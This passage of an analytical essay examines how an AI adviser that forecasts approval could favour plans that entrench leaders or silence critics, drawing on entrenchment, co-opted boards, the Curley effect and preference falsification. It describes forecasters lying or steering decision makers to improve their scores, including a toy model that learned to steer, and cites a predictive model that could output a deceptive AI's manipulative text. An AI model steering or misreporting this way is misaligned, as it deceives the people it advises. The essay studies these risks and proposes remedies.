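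Random decisions would help, because they don't depend on anything else about the world. Hanson suggests that a futarchy randomly reject 5% of the proposals it would otherwise have adopted, which does less harm than adopting bad ones at random. A reader asked whether the bets would have to be conditional on the rejection being random, and it seems they would. Otherwise, if traders expect an even chance that the market will favour a proposal, fewer than one rejection in twenty would be random, and the price would still mostly reflect ordinary rejections.

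The two sides disagree less than the words "fundamental" and "minor" suggest. Dynomight wants more conditional markets, provided that people read them as cautiously as they read observational statistics, and Hanson accepts that the price–information–decision sequence ruins them. They disagree about how easily real institutions can avoid that sequence. There is little practical evidence either way. Manifold's traders used decision markets to beat a human opponent 4–3 at rock paper scissors, but the person who reported the result hesitates to call it a meaningful test. A president would find Hanson's remedies awkward, since few governments could let officials with secret briefings bet on policy. An AI adviser with access to the same briefings might find the remedies easier to use.

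### Approval that the decision really does cause

Even if the adviser's causal forecasts were perfect, it would recommend decisions that change who approves or what approvers believe, because those decisions do cause approval.

If thousands of identical governments drew their vaccine plans by lot, the plans wouldn't depend on the circumstances that would otherwise have led a president to choose them, so differences in approval would have to come from the plans themselves. Presidents would still approve the plan with factories in marginal districts and managers who write their own results about 82% of the time, against 61.5% for the plan most likely to work. Randomisation removes common causes of the decision and the verdict, such as the shock in the example of the pause, but the decision can still affect the verdict through an election, an official report or a frightened critic.

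FutureSearch's standard instructions tell the forecaster to count all downstream consequences, including other people's reactions. That suits a grantmaker, the firm's main example, who wants to know whether a public grant may attract other funders. When the outcome is approval, the same instructions bring in the composition, belief and reporting effects as well as the quality effect. FutureSearch points out that there is no single causal forecast of a donation, since a donor may or may not want to include follow-on funding. Forecasting skill can't settle which consequences to count, so somebody has to choose them.

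Decision markets have the same weakness. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes an online organisation that adopts a proposal if traders expect its token to be worth at least 2% more with the proposal than without it. A firm that supplies trading services asks for a $500,000 grant in return for work worth $100,000. Paying would lower the token from 1.00 to 0.99, so the proposal ought to fail. But the firm also threatens to withdraw its services if the organisation refuses, which lowers the token's value after a refusal to 0.965. The token is now worth 2.6% more with the grant than without it, and the proposal passes. Both forecasts are accurate, and both are causal. The firm gained by making the alternative worse, much as leaders can gain approval by changing the people who judge them. The post identifies only one defence against every attack it lists, which is for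 trusted reviewers to reject such proposals before trading starts. It warns that these reviewers could then let through their own malicious proposals.

### Asking what a leader who approved had done

Someone can also reverse the question and ask a language model what the government did, given that the leader approved. A staff member might give the model a news report dated two years ahead, in which the president looks back on the vaccine programme with satisfaction, and have it write the paragraphs describing the programme. The staff would then adopt the programme it described.

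*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines requests of this kind. It treats a language model as a model of the world that predicts what its "cameras" will show, meaning whatever process collects its training text. When a user supplies an observation, the model infers which states of the world, including earlier ones, most likely produced it. If someone digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was probably there yesterday. But users can specify only observations. They can ask for worlds where the camera shows a diamond in the vault, and these will include worlds where a thief has taken the diamond and put a screen in front of the camera. Similarly, the staff can specify that the president said yes, but not that the president was well informed and free to say no.

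Suppose one possible world in ten is *controlled*, meaning that the government picks the judges or decides what they see, and they approve of any decision with probability 0.95. In the other nine, which are open, they approve half the time. Bayes' rule gives the share of controlled worlds among those with a recorded approval:

0.1 × 0.95 / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.17.

Suppose the staff ask for a government that won approval for four separate decisions, and that the four verdicts are independent within each kind of world. Each approval multiplies the odds of control by 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9, so four approvals raise the controlled share to 59%. A low starting share gives only limited protection, because ten approvals would raise a share of one in a thousand to 38%.

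This calculation leaves out the benefit the staff were hoping for, which is that approval in an open world is evidence of a good decision. Suppose instead that several reviews judge the same decision, and that half of all decisions are good. In an open world, each review approves of a good decision with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.2, so the average probability of approval is still 0.5. In a controlled world, each review approves with probability 0.95 whether the decision is good or bad.

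| Approvals required | Share of worlds that are controlled | Chance that the decision was good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 17% | 75% |
| 4 | 31% | 84% |
| 10 | 55% | 72% |
| 20 | 87% | 56% |

If we select decisions that have a little approval, we are much more likely to pick a good one. But if we require unanimous approval from a long series of reviews, we mostly select governments that nobody can criticise, and the decision is hardly more likely to be good than one picked at random.

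Hubinger and colleagues give the same warning about unlikely observations in general. Their example is a request for a full solution to AI alignment, dated one year from now. Ordinary research is very unlikely to produce one so soon, so a good predictive model may predict a "solution" written by a deceptive AI to manipulate its readers. The risk appears once a request goes beyond what people would probably achieve anyway, because other explanations for the text can then become more likely.

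They suggest adding observations to rule out unwanted explanations, such as parodies of research. For approval, this works only with evidence that would be hard to produce in a controlled world. Praise from four more ministers would make a controlled world more likely. If a favourable foreign audit appeared in 80% of open worlds with an approval and 20% of controlled ones, observing it would lower the share of controlled worlds after one approval from 17% to 5%.

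Starting from high approval and asking which plan came before it also has a drawback that a causal forecast avoids. Some of the plans this returns would help a government gain control over the people who judge it, but others are just careless plans from countries where the government already had that control. The careless plans may please nobody when a president adopts them in an open country.

### What an accuracy score rewards

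Leaders will prefer advisers with good forecasting records, which creates another incentive. An adviser can improve its record without forecasting any better if its advice leads to more predictable approvers. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the result, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. An honest forecast of *p* then has an expected squared error of *p*(1 − *p*). That is 0.25 for an approver who says yes half the time and 0.0475 for one who says yes 95% of the time.

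Training a model on historical records doesn't reward it for influencing outcomes, because a forecast can't change the past. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists other ways the behaviour could arise. A model may learn to search for the forecasts that will score best, or competition may eliminate models that don't influence outcomes. If governments keep the advisers with the best records, an adviser whose clients have captive approvers will tend to outlast an equally skilled one whose clients face open elections.

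The forecaster's power also matters. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of research on predictions that change what they predict, compares a firm without such power to a trader who has to accept the market price, and a firm with it to one who can set the price. Only the firm with power can gain by changing conditions. In a simple model in the review, neither of two firms offering perfect substitutes has any power, but a president's only adviser is much more like a monopolist.

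A forecaster can also steer a leader by lying about the options it wants the leader to reject. Hudson retells an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010), which works equally well with approval as the outcome. One plan has a 50% chance of approval and another has 25%. The forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happened. If it reports honestly, the leader takes the first plan and the expected score is −0.69. If it claims that the first plan has only a 20% chance, the leader takes the second, and the forecaster's honest 25% forecast for that plan gives it a higher expected score of −0.56. The lie goes undetected because the leader never tries the first plan.

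Othman and Sandholm proved that if the leader always takes the option that looks best, no symmetric scoring rule (one that treats all outcomes alike) can give a forecaster the right incentives. Some asymmetric rules can. Another solution, which Hudson credits to Chen and colleagues, is for the leader to choose at random, giving every option some chance, even terrible ones.

Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed in 2020 that the expert choose the action and be rewarded in proportion to how much the decision maker values the result. The expert then wants what the decision maker wants. Hudson notes that this can fail when outcomes change the decision maker's preferences or their ability to report honestly. Decisions that raise approval by changing the approver make these same changes.

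Hudson's own scheme uses at least two forecasters and subtracts from each one's score the average score of the others. The leader believes the most favourable forecast for each option and takes the option that then looks best. Forecasters no longer gain by steering the leader towards a predictable option, because that makes the task easier for all of them and the gains cancel out. A forecaster who lies can also lose to an honest one. If one of two forecasters gives the better plan a 20% chance, the other can honestly say 50%, so the leader takes that plan and the honest forecaster finishes 0.22 ahead on average. Hudson proves that when forecasters know the true probabilities, the leader ends up with the best option in every equilibrium, and that any symmetric rule that achieves this must be zero-sum.

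Hudson also tested the idea in a toy world with eight actions and eight outcomes. A model that trained alone learned to steer the decision maker towards predictable actions. Its forecasts across all the actions became less accurate, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scores, both the forecasts and the results kept improving. But the proofs assume that the forecasters share the same information, and the toy result may not carry over to advice for governments.

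At best, the scheme makes the forecasts honest. Two honest forecasters would both report 82% for the plan that uses marginal districts and self-written results, and a leader who wants the best chance of approval would choose it. Hudson's proofs hold for a leader with preferences over any outcomes, so the forecasters could also predict whether the vaccine will work and who will be president. A leader who saw those forecasts could reject a plan that wins approval by keeping allies in office. But somebody has to record whether the vaccine worked before anyone can score the forecasts. If the programme's managers keep that record, both forecasters will score best by predicting what the managers will write.

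## Keeping the leader in office and choosing the successor

The vaccine example assumed that a rival president would judge the same results more harshly than an ally. If all office-holders judged the same results alike, an adviser could gain nothing by influencing who holds office. We can test whether they judge differently by looking at banks and companies, where a bad loan or a failing subsidiary often stays on the books while the person in charge changes.

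### What new bosses do with old mistakes

Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, studied 132 California banks over nine years. They expected banks to become less committed to problem loans when senior managers left. Consistent with this, executive departures predicted both how much banks set aside for loan losses and how many bad loans they wrote off. Neither measure predicted departures, which is evidence against the explanation that executives lost their jobs because of the bad loans, though a board may know that loans are bad before the accounts show it.

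Weisbach (1995), in *CEO Turnover and the Firms Investment Decisions*, found something similar in companies that had recently made acquisitions. When the management changed, a company became more likely to sell an acquisition at a loss, or to sell one that the press considered unprofitable. The probability rose about as much after apparent retirements at 65 as after resignations, so it's hard to attribute the sales to boards sacking chief executives for bad deals. But companies in the study sold only ten acquisitions after a change of chief executive.

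Pan, Wang and Weisbach (2013), in *CEO Investment Cycles*, repeated the test with 5,420 changes of chief executive at 2,991 American firms. A firm's average chance of selling or closing some of its operations fell from 21.2% in the year after the change to 13.7% by the eighth year. The extra sales were of units that the previous chief executive had set up and that were in the least profitable tenth for their industry. The pattern also held when the predecessor had died, fallen ill or retired.

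Pan and colleagues found that firms with a single line of business that promoted an insider showed about as much of the pattern as other firms. If new chief executives were simply selling whatever didn't suit their skills, these firms should show much less of it, and the units sold needn't be bad ones. They also found that if the old chief executive stayed on as chairman, and so still helped to judge past decisions, the firm was 23% less likely to get rid of one of that person's failing units in the next three years.

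The old chief executive may also have known more about the business or been more optimistic about it. *In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) isolates another cause, the money already spent. In some mergers, the buyer agrees to pay a fixed number of its own shares, so if the stock market rises between signing and completion, the buyer pays more for the same business. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of these accidental price changes made a later sale of the business 8–9% less likely. The effect shrank by 30–50% once the chief executive who made the deal had left, so part of the reluctance to sell came from that executive's personal involvement in the purchase.

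It's tempting to conclude that newcomers see the truth and authors don't, but the best-controlled study of banks suggests otherwise. Sarkar, Subramanian and Tantri (2019), in *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks*, looked at 79 retirements at Indian state-owned banks, where chief executives have to leave at an age that the government sets for all its employees. Provisions for bad loans, measured against income, rose by 8.5% in the new chief executive's first quarter, and lending fell by 7% during the year of the change. The study compares three explanations:

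- New chief executives might exaggerate the losses they inherit so that later profits look better. Accountants call this a *big bath*. But the extra provisions mostly anticipated loans that really did go bad later, and a pure accounting trick shouldn't move the share price.
- They might be telling the truth about loans that their predecessors had hidden. Share prices should then rise, but they fell by 1.7% around the new chief executive's first results. Nor did the fall in lending come from cutting off borrowers whom the bank had been propping up.
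- They might be protecting themselves from blame for risks they don't yet understand. Sarkar and colleagues favour this explanation.

A new leader's verdict on a decision may be as self-interested as that of the leader who made it. Selling a subsidiary or writing off a loan costs money, so it is arguably stronger evidence of what the person in charge thinks than answering "no" on a review date. This supports the assumption in the vaccine example that the verdict depends on who gives it.

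### Entrenchment

A leader can use a decision to *entrench* themselves, which means making it harmful to replace them. The people who could remove the leader then have a good reason not to, so the leader is still in office on the review date and judges their own decision.

*Management Entrenchment* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1989) shows how this can happen without threats or fraud. In the paper's examples, a secretary designs a filing system that nobody else can figure out, and a plant manager is always in the middle of a project that only he can finish. In another, the chief executive of a railway with spare cash can upgrade the track or pay the money out to shareholders. If that executive is the best person available to run a railway, upgrading the track makes the shareholders more dependent on him, even if they would have done better with the cash.

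In the model, a manager invests an amount *I* in a business that suits their skills. Let *a* be the manager's ability in that business, *r* the lower ability of the best replacement, *B*(*I*) the return per unit of ability, and *p* the cost of each unit invested. The firm is worth *aB*(*I*) − *pI* under the manager. The investment can't be undone, so under the replacement the firm is worth *rB*(*I*) − *pI*. The cost of replacing the manager is the difference:

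(*a* − *r*)*B*(*I*)

The owners want investment to stop when another dollar of it brings in less than a dollar. But the cost of replacing the manager doesn't depend on what the investment cost, so it keeps rising as long as another dollar brings in anything at all. A manager who owns only a small share of the firm bears little of the waste and can bargain for higher pay as replacement gets more expensive, so they keep investing after the owners would want them to stop.

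As an invented example, suppose spending *I* million dollars on track brings in 20√*I* million under the manager and 16√*I* million under the replacement.

| Investment | Firm's value under the manager | Firm's value under the replacement | Cost of replacing the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $100 million | $60 million | $40 million |
| $256 million | $64 million | $0 | $64 million |

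The owners would choose $100 million, but a manager would choose $256 million if they owned a tenth of the shares and their pay rose by a third of any increase in the cost of replacing the manager. The manager would choose the larger amount because it raises their pay by $8 million and lowers the value of their shares by $4.4 million.

The board may realize later that the track was a mistake, but by then the money will already have been spent. It can only compare the $320 million the track will bring in under this manager with the $256 million it would bring in under someone else, so it sensibly keeps the manager.

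Shleifer and Vishny's manager wants higher pay, but an adviser that maximises predicted approval would find the same wasteful investment useful. Suppose complaints arise about the manager that are unrelated to the track, and the board puts the cost of ignoring them at anything from zero to $80 million, all figures equally likely. The board dismisses the manager if that cost exceeds the cost of a replacement, so the manager has a 50% chance of surviving after the sound investment and an 80% chance after the wasteful one. Suppose also that the manager would approve of either investment with probability 0.9, while a successor would approve of the sound one with probability 0.5 and the wasteful one with probability 0.3. Predicted approval is then 0.70 for the sound investment and 0.78 for the wasteful one.

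Hiring extra workers doesn't entrench a manager, because a replacement can fire them, but building a specialised plant that would sell only at a heavy loss does. Shleifer and Vishny also predict that managers will leave too many of the firm's contracts unwritten. In the vaccine example, a programme that rests on the president's private understandings with manufacturers would be harder to hand over than one with published contracts, and voters might reasonably hesitate to change presidents halfway through. The model also predicts that when a rival is better than the leader at running the current business, the leader has a reason to move into a new one where the rival isn't better.

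### Choosing who comes next

When a term limit or retirement age forces a leader out, a decision can still gain approval by affecting who comes next. It might change who is eligible, who chooses the successor, or what gets candidates promoted.

Eligibility rules that look harmless can affect who judges a plan. Suppose the president's vaccine plan sets up a new agency, and its founding law requires future directors to have worked in the programme for five years. It's reasonable to require experience, but if the director gives the verdict on the programme, the approver will have spent years building it.

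A company's board is supposed to supervise the chief executive and dismiss them if they do badly, but the chief executive usually has a say in who joins it. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, define *co-option* as the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office. In their sample of large, medium and small American listed companies from 1996 to 2010, this share averaged 0.47.

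Poor performance normally makes a chief executive more likely to lose the job. This link was about two-thirds weaker when co-option, the share of directors who joined under the current chief executive, was one standard deviation higher. Chief executives with more co-opted boards also earned more, though their pay did not depend more on results, and their firms spent more on plant and equipment. Co-opted directors who met the usual definition of independence supervised no better than other co-opted directors. Independent directors who had joined before the chief executive took office were associated with stricter supervision.

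Chief executives who do well may stay longer and so outlast more directors, which would produce high co-option and few dismissals even if co-opted directors were no more lenient than others. Coles and colleagues therefore tested a measure of co-option that is uncorrelated with the chief executive's time in office, and got similar results. They also used a 2002 change in stock exchange rules that required a majority of independent directors. The change was meant to make boards more independent, but firms without such a majority mostly complied by appointing new directors, which increased the share appointed under the current chief executive for reasons unrelated to how the chief executive was doing. The results mostly held. One weakness is that the study counts any departure before the age of 60 as forced, because companies rarely admit to firing a chief executive.

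A board votes by majority, so replacing some of its members can have a surprisingly large effect on the result. Suppose nine directors vote independently on whether they approve of a past decision, and existing directors vote yes with probability 0.4 and co-opted ones with probability 0.8. The chance of a majority for yes is 27% with no co-opted directors, 70% with four (close to the average that Coles and colleagues found), and 98% with nine.

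Pan and colleagues' data suggest that this extra approval doesn't reflect better decisions. Investors marked the company's shares down after 39% of its acquisition announcements in a chief executive's first three years and 58% in later years, yet the company was buying more in those later years. Once the researchers accounted for the share of directors appointed under the chief executive, time in office did not help explain the rise in investment. To check that co-option was the cause, they looked at new directors who had joined because older ones reached retirement age, and investment still rose. An adviser that maximised the board's approval would count the later years as a success and would be less likely to notice the decline than one that used the share price.

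### The loyalty index

In Shulman's example, a party promotes candidates on their loyalty scores and has an AI maximise those scores. The AI can raise the average by selecting people who already believe the party line (a composition effect) or by changing the beliefs of existing members (a belief effect). Either way, high scorers are promoted and eventually run the party. They then decide what counts as loyalty for the next generation, and when they judge the party's past, they give the verdict they were selected and trained to give.

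Shulman contrasts this with Mikhail Gorbachev, who rose to the top of the Soviet system while thinking that much of it was terrible. Gorbachev wanted to preserve the Soviet Union but wouldn't use violence to hold it together. A good enough loyalty index would have stopped someone like him from rising. That would have spared the older generation an unfavourable verdict, but it would also have removed one of the few ways they had of finding out what was wrong.

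Nobody needs to intend the final result. In another of Shulman's examples in the 80,000 Hours interview, Iran's ruling clerics notice that some AIs weaken people's faith and others strengthen it. They choose more of the second kind, and use these AIs themselves. The clerics already compete to look more devout than one another, so each round of choices can be more extreme than the last. In the loyalty example, the authorities can also change the party line whenever they want, so officials have to be able to believe sincerely in whatever it currently is, an ability that probably doesn't help much in judging a vaccine programme.

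Shulman suggests two modest remedies. Researchers could study and publicise these dynamics, which would at least warn leaders who don't want to delude themselves. Developers in freer countries could refuse to supply models for this purpose, though that fails if a capable model is free to download. Shulman's best guess is that AI will greatly improve people's grasp of the facts overall, so the loyalty index is a warning about a particular use of AI rather than a prediction.

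### An AI forecast of replacing the chief executive

FutureSearch's *Dump the CEO, Thirty Years Later* (2026) tries out Hanson's idea with an AI forecaster in place of a market. The forecaster considered two decisions each for Boeing, Intuit, Adobe, Bank of America, 3M, Disney, Tesla and UnitedHealth. The board could keep the chief executive for now, or it could decide to remove them within three months and look for a successor. The outcome was earnings per share over the last four quarters reported by the end of August 2029.

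The median forecast was lower after a replacement at all eight companies. At Boeing it fell from $7.13 to $5.93, and at Disney from $7.48 to $6.98. At Tesla it hardly moved, from $2.35 to $2.33. At the other seven companies, the gaps were 5–12% of the range between the forecaster's 10th and 90th percentiles. A second run gave similar gaps. When the forecaster predicted share prices instead, replacement again looked worse at all eight companies, and Tesla's median fell from $430 to $320. FutureSearch thinks Tesla's median dropped because investors pay extra for Elon Musk's presence, whatever the company earns.

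FutureSearch takes the stable gaps as a reason to trust the method, but a forecaster can repeat the same mistake. As another check, FutureSearch asked for ordinary earnings forecasts without mentioning any decision. These should have been close to the forecasts for keeping the chief executive, since boards usually do. But at four of the eight companies, the difference was at least as large as the predicted effect of a replacement. At Boeing, the ordinary forecast was the same as the forecast for replacing the chief executive. A board also only partly meets FutureSearch's own conditions for a causal forecast, since it can keep someone at one meeting and dismiss them at the next.

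The choice of outcome is the most useful part of the exercise here. FutureSearch used earnings under standard American accounting rules (GAAP) instead of adjusted earnings, which companies calculate in their own way. A new chief executive can easily redefine adjusted earnings, for instance by leaving out the cost of a reorganisation. If the forecaster had predicted that figure, replacement might have looked better only because the new chief executive would calculate it more favourably. FutureSearch also wanted to count write-downs and restructuring charges, because a change of chief executive causes some of them.

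Standard rules still leave managers some freedom over when to recognise a loss, as the bank studies show. A successor who arrived in late 2026 could write down old assets in 2027, before the four quarters that count, and report higher profits in 2029 because there was less left to depreciate. But this freedom is much narrower than being able to redefine the measure.

Now suppose the outcome were the board's later approval of its decision. By 2029, the chief executive in office would have influenced the appointment of some of the directors judging that decision. Suppose the old chief executive, if kept, would have appointed six of the nine directors by then, and a replacement only two. As before, each director approves with probability 0.8 if the chief executive in office appointed them, and 0.4 otherwise. The board would then approve of keeping the old chief executive with probability 88%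 and of replacing them with probability 47%, even if earnings were identical. An adviser seeking approval would favour whichever chief executive could appoint directors faster.

### How AI could change the cost of entrenchment

A leader who wants to stay in office against the rules has always needed other people to cooperate. Shulman argues that democracies avoid coups partly because the losing side expects fair treatment and another chance to win, and partly because soldiers, police and others would refuse to help overthrow the system. AI that can do the work of soldiers and police could remove the need for their consent. An adviser that forecasts approval would then find more ways to keep its client in office, with fewer drawbacks.

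Shulman suggests protections meant to ensure that security forces can still refuse to join a coup. Designers would build police and military AI systems to refuse, rival factions would audit the systems jointly, and changing the systems' rules would require much more than a bare majority. He also suggests faster court supervision, and perhaps more frequent elections if technology starts to change a country beyond recognition within a single term. He admits that these changes would need a lot of foresight and would meet great resistance.

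AI could also entrench leaders in the less visible way that Shleifer and Vishny describe. An AI adviser that had spent four years learning one president's contacts, priorities and private judgments might be much less useful to the next, so buying it would resemble buying the track in the railway example.

But AI could also make leaders easier to replace. It could help a newcomer understand the secretary's filing system or the plant manager's half-finished project. In the railway example, suppose AI tools let the replacement earn 19√*I* million from the track instead of 16√*I* million. The same self-interested manager would then invest only about $132 million, and replacing them would cost $11.5 million instead of $64 million. Which effect is larger may depend on who controls the records and systems. A successor can use them from the first day if they belong to the office. If they belong to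 the leader's own team, the successor may lose access to them, or everyone may have a reason to keep the leader on.

### When continuity is worth having

Keeping a leader is often sensible. Long projects suffer when the people in charge keep changing, and the Indian banks lent less and lost market value when a new chief executive took over only because the previous one had reached retirement age. FutureSearch's forecaster predicted that replacing the leader would slightly lower earnings at every company it considered.

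*The bright side of co‐opted boards* links co-opted boards to more innovation, mainly through co-opted independent directors. It confirms that dismissal is less closely tied to performance at firms with more of these directors, but treats this as an advantage because managers who could lose their jobs over one failed experiment have a good reason not to try any. *Executive Compensation and the Optimality of Managerial Entrenchment* argues that owners may want to entrench a manager. Deferred pay gives managers a reason to keep working hard only if they trust the promise, and they may not trust it if the firm can fire them before the money is due.

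These are good arguments for keeping some leaders, but they don't make a kept leader's approval evidence that keeping them was right. If continuity helps, the benefit should appear in things other than the leader's own verdict, such as patents, earnings or working vaccines. The adviser preferred plan B, the vaccine plan with factories in marginal districts, even with its chance of producing a working vaccine at 0.4. Continuity might have helped plan B run better, but it would have had to raise that chance to 0.7 to make the plan as good as plan A.

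## Removing or silencing people who would disapprove

A decision can raise measured approval in an electorate, a workforce or a committee even if the leader stays the same and the results get worse. This can happen because critics leave the group (a composition effect) or because they stay but withhold some of their criticism (a reporting effect).

### The Curley effect

James Michael Curley served four terms as mayor of Boston between 1914 and 1950. His most loyal voters were poor Irish Bostonians, and his fiercest opponents were richer Protestants of English descent. When a British officer asked for permission to recruit soldiers in the city during the First World War, Curley replied, "Take every damn one of them."

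In *The Curley Effect*, Glaeser and Shleifer (2005) use Curley's name for the strategy of increasing one's share of the electorate through policies that make the place poorer. In their model, a city has two groups of voters. The mayor taxes one group and gives the money to the mayor's own group, but wastes part of it in the process. People vote based on group loyalty, what they have gained or lost from the mayor's policies, and how much they personally like the candidates. They can also move away.

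Suppose each group has 50,000 voters, and the mayor has the support of 70% of one group and 30% of the other, which makes 50% overall. A wasteful tax raises support in the favoured group to 71% and lowers it in the taxed group to 28%. If everyone stays, the mayor's share falls to 49.5%. But if 5,000 of the taxed voters leave, the mayor gets 48,100 votes out of 95,000, which is a majority of 50.6% despite being 1,900 fewer votes than before the tax.

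For a small tax, and if personal likings are spread evenly, Glaeser and Shleifer's condition for the tax to raise the mayor's vote share can be rearranged as:

2(1 − *p*) × *m* × *v* > (1 − τ) × *w*

- *p* is the chance that the challenger comes from the mayor's own group.
- *m* is the proportion by which each unit of tax shrinks the taxed group's share of the electorate.
- *v* is the strength of group loyalty.
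- τ is the fraction of the tax that reaches the favoured group, so 1 − τ is the waste.
- *w* is how strongly people's votes respond to what the policy gives or costs them.

The left side is the gain from departures and the right side is the loss from the waste. If nobody moves, *m* is zero and a wasteful tax always loses votes.

In this model, easier emigration makes *m* larger and the bad policy more attractive. Economists have usually expected the opposite, that mobility restrains governments, because a city that treats people badly loses them and their taxes. The favoured group can lose too. If Irish workers earn more when English workers and employers are around, their departure lowers Irish wages, possibly by more than the transfers are worth.

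A longer horizon also makes the policy more attractive, because people resent a tax at once but take years to move. In the example, if 1,000 of the taxed voters leave each year, the policy hurts the mayor at any election in the first two years and helps from the third year on. Similarly, for a president's adviser, a later review date gives a vaccine programme more time to show results but also gives critics more time to leave.

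Glaeser and Shleifer assume that the mayor cares only about winning. A mayor who also wants a rich city has less reason to drive people out, and might try to attract jobs that bring in commuters, who pay taxes but can't vote. Term limits would also help, because they shorten the time a mayor has to benefit from departures.

### Boston, Detroit and Zimbabwe

On his first day in office, Curley announced a plan to sell a central public garden and spend the money on neighbourhood parks. Nothing came of it, but over the following decades he built playgrounds and bathhouses in Irish districts while the cobblestones of wealthy Beacon Hill fell apart. He also constantly insulted the city's Protestants. Insults suit the strategy because they may drive opponents out at no cost to the treasury. Between 1910 and 1950, Boston's population grew by 19.5%, compared with 63.9% for the whole country. Boston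 grew more slowly than any other American city that had more than 300,000 people in 1910.

Curley's own results fit the theory less well. He lost five elections for mayor, four of them from 1937 on, when the Protestant exodus was far advanced. One possible reason, based on the model, is that group loyalty gives a mayor no advantage over a challenger from the same group, and a mayor who drives out the other group will presumably face more such challengers.

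The pattern was similar in Detroit, where Coleman Young was elected the first black mayor in 1973 by four percentage points. More than 90% of white voters chose his opponent, and every black precinct backed Young. He later cut the police force by 20%, rubbish collection fell by half, and a 1982 referendum raised the income tax on residents from 2% to 3%. Between 1970 and 1990, the black share of the population rose from 43.7% to 75.7%. If nine in ten black residents and one in ten others had voted for Young throughout, that change alone would have raised his vote share from 45% to 71%. He beat his last white opponent by 32 points, but a black opponent in 1989 by only 12.

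Over the same two decades, Detroit lost about a third of its people, and unemployment roughly doubled. Young always said he supported integration, and Glaeser and Shleifer admit they can't be sure he meant to drive anyone out. The car industry was declining, white Americans were moving to suburbs all over the country, and some white residents left Detroit out of racist hostility to Young.

The intention is much clearer in Zimbabwe. After President Robert Mugabe lost a constitutional referendum in 2000, his party organised invasions of about 1,500 white-owned farms. He told white Zimbabweans that they were free to go to Britain and offered to show them the exit. But they were a small group, so their departure can't have directly changed the vote count much. Mugabe complained that they had mobilised their farm workers against him. This looks more like a government taking away the resources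 that its opponents use in politics, a wider strategy that the earlier working paper version of *The Curley Effect* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2002) describes.

These cases illustrate the model more than they test it, since they were chosen because they seemed to fit. Glaeser and Shleifer also ask why New York's Irish mayors didn't copy Curley. They conjecture that New York's size, 303 square miles to Boston's 48, made it harder to move out and commute back.

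Italy provides a better test of the first step, that policy drives people out. Bellodi, Docquier and colleagues (2024), in *Digging up Trenches*, compared municipalities where a populist candidate for mayor narrowly won with those where the populist narrowly lost. Because the races were so close, the two groups probably didn't differ much beforehand. A populist win reduced the net inflow of Italian citizens by 35–50 people a year, and the effect was strongest among graduates. The comparison doesn't show that the mayors wanted anyone to leave, or that the departures won them votes later.

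A leader can also bring supporters in. Bellodi and colleagues cite a finding by Schmutz and Verdugo (2023) that electing a left-wing mayor in France instead of a right-wing one increases immigration, mainly through public housing. Schmutz and Verdugo point out that immigrants there overwhelmingly favour left-wing parties, so mayors may have an electoral reason to attract or repel them.

### Preference falsification

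Critics who stay can still go uncounted if they hide their disapproval. The economist Timur Kuran distinguishes a person's *private preference*, which they would express in a secret ballot, from their *public preference*, which they express openly. *Preference falsification* is choosing a public preference that differs from the private one because of social pressure.

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, models the choice of which side to support in public as a trade-off between reputation and integrity. People are rewarded or punished for the side they choose, and the rewards for joining a side grow with the number of people already on it. They also suffer psychologically when they say what they don't believe. They ignore how their choice affects who governs, because one person has too little influence to matter. Someone who hates the government will therefore praise it as long as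 the opposition looks weak enough.

Suppose ten officials all privately disapprove of a vaccine programme. One will object whatever the others do. Two will object once two others have, and the remaining seven need three, four, five, six, seven, eight and nine others respectively. Only the first official objects, so recorded approval is 90% if silence counts as approval. Now suppose one of the two officials who needed two others becomes slightly braver and needs only one. That official objects too, and the rest follow one by one until all ten have objected. Recorded approval falls from 90% to zero, although nobody's opinion has changed.

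Kuran uses this mechanism to explain why revolutions surprise even people well placed to foresee them. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fell, a CIA study found his position very secure. As late as spring 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini privately doubted that the revolution he led would succeed. Lenin told an audience in early 1917 that older men like himself wouldn't live to see Russia's revolution.

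The surprise at the revolutions Kuran studied is well documented, but it is weaker evidence than it seems that people had been hiding their opinions. Private opinion may have changed quickly in those months, which would also have surprised everyone. Kuran chose revolutions that nobody foresaw, and nobody had measured private preferences beforehand. Measuring those preferences requires a way of asking people that protects those who answer.

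### Yes men

Even people who are not afraid may hide what they know because they are rewarded for agreeing. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) shows how this can happen in a firm that bases pay on a superior's subjective judgment.

In *Why Yes Men*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes a boss who wants to know some number and has a rough estimate of it. An employee can find a better estimate by working harder. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can check the employee's work only against the boss's own estimate, and so pays more when the two are close.

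Suppose an employee is estimating how many months a factory will need to produce a vaccine, and the employee's research points to 20. An employee who knows nothing about the boss's view does best by reporting 20, because the boss's estimate is probably near the truth too. But if the employee hears that the boss is hoping for 12 months, the employee's best guess at the boss's estimate might fall to 14, and the employee then does best by reporting 14. The boss sees that the two estimates are similar and becomes more confident, although the employee partly copied the boss's.

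The firm can stop this by dropping performance pay, but then employees have less reason to do the research. Prendergast argues that firms may rationally accept that loss to keep their staff honest, and that the problem leads to senior managers making more of the decisions.

Later theorists disagree about how hard it is to avoid the trade-off. *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 2000) shows that an optimal contract can get both effort and truthful reports from the employee. *On young Turks and yes men* (Häfner and Taylor, 2022) finds in a different model that paying an adviser to do research still tempts the adviser to misreport the size of an effect, though not its direction.

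Hanson objects that real bosses surrounded by yes men usually make their opinions obvious, though in Prendergast's model they should hide them until the employee has reported. Hanson's explanation is that these bosses have bosses too, who may take disagreement from below as a sign of incompetence. If so, a better contract won't help much, because the boss wants agreement more than information. This seems to fit a president facing a review of the vaccine programme fairly well.

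### Measuring silence in Russia

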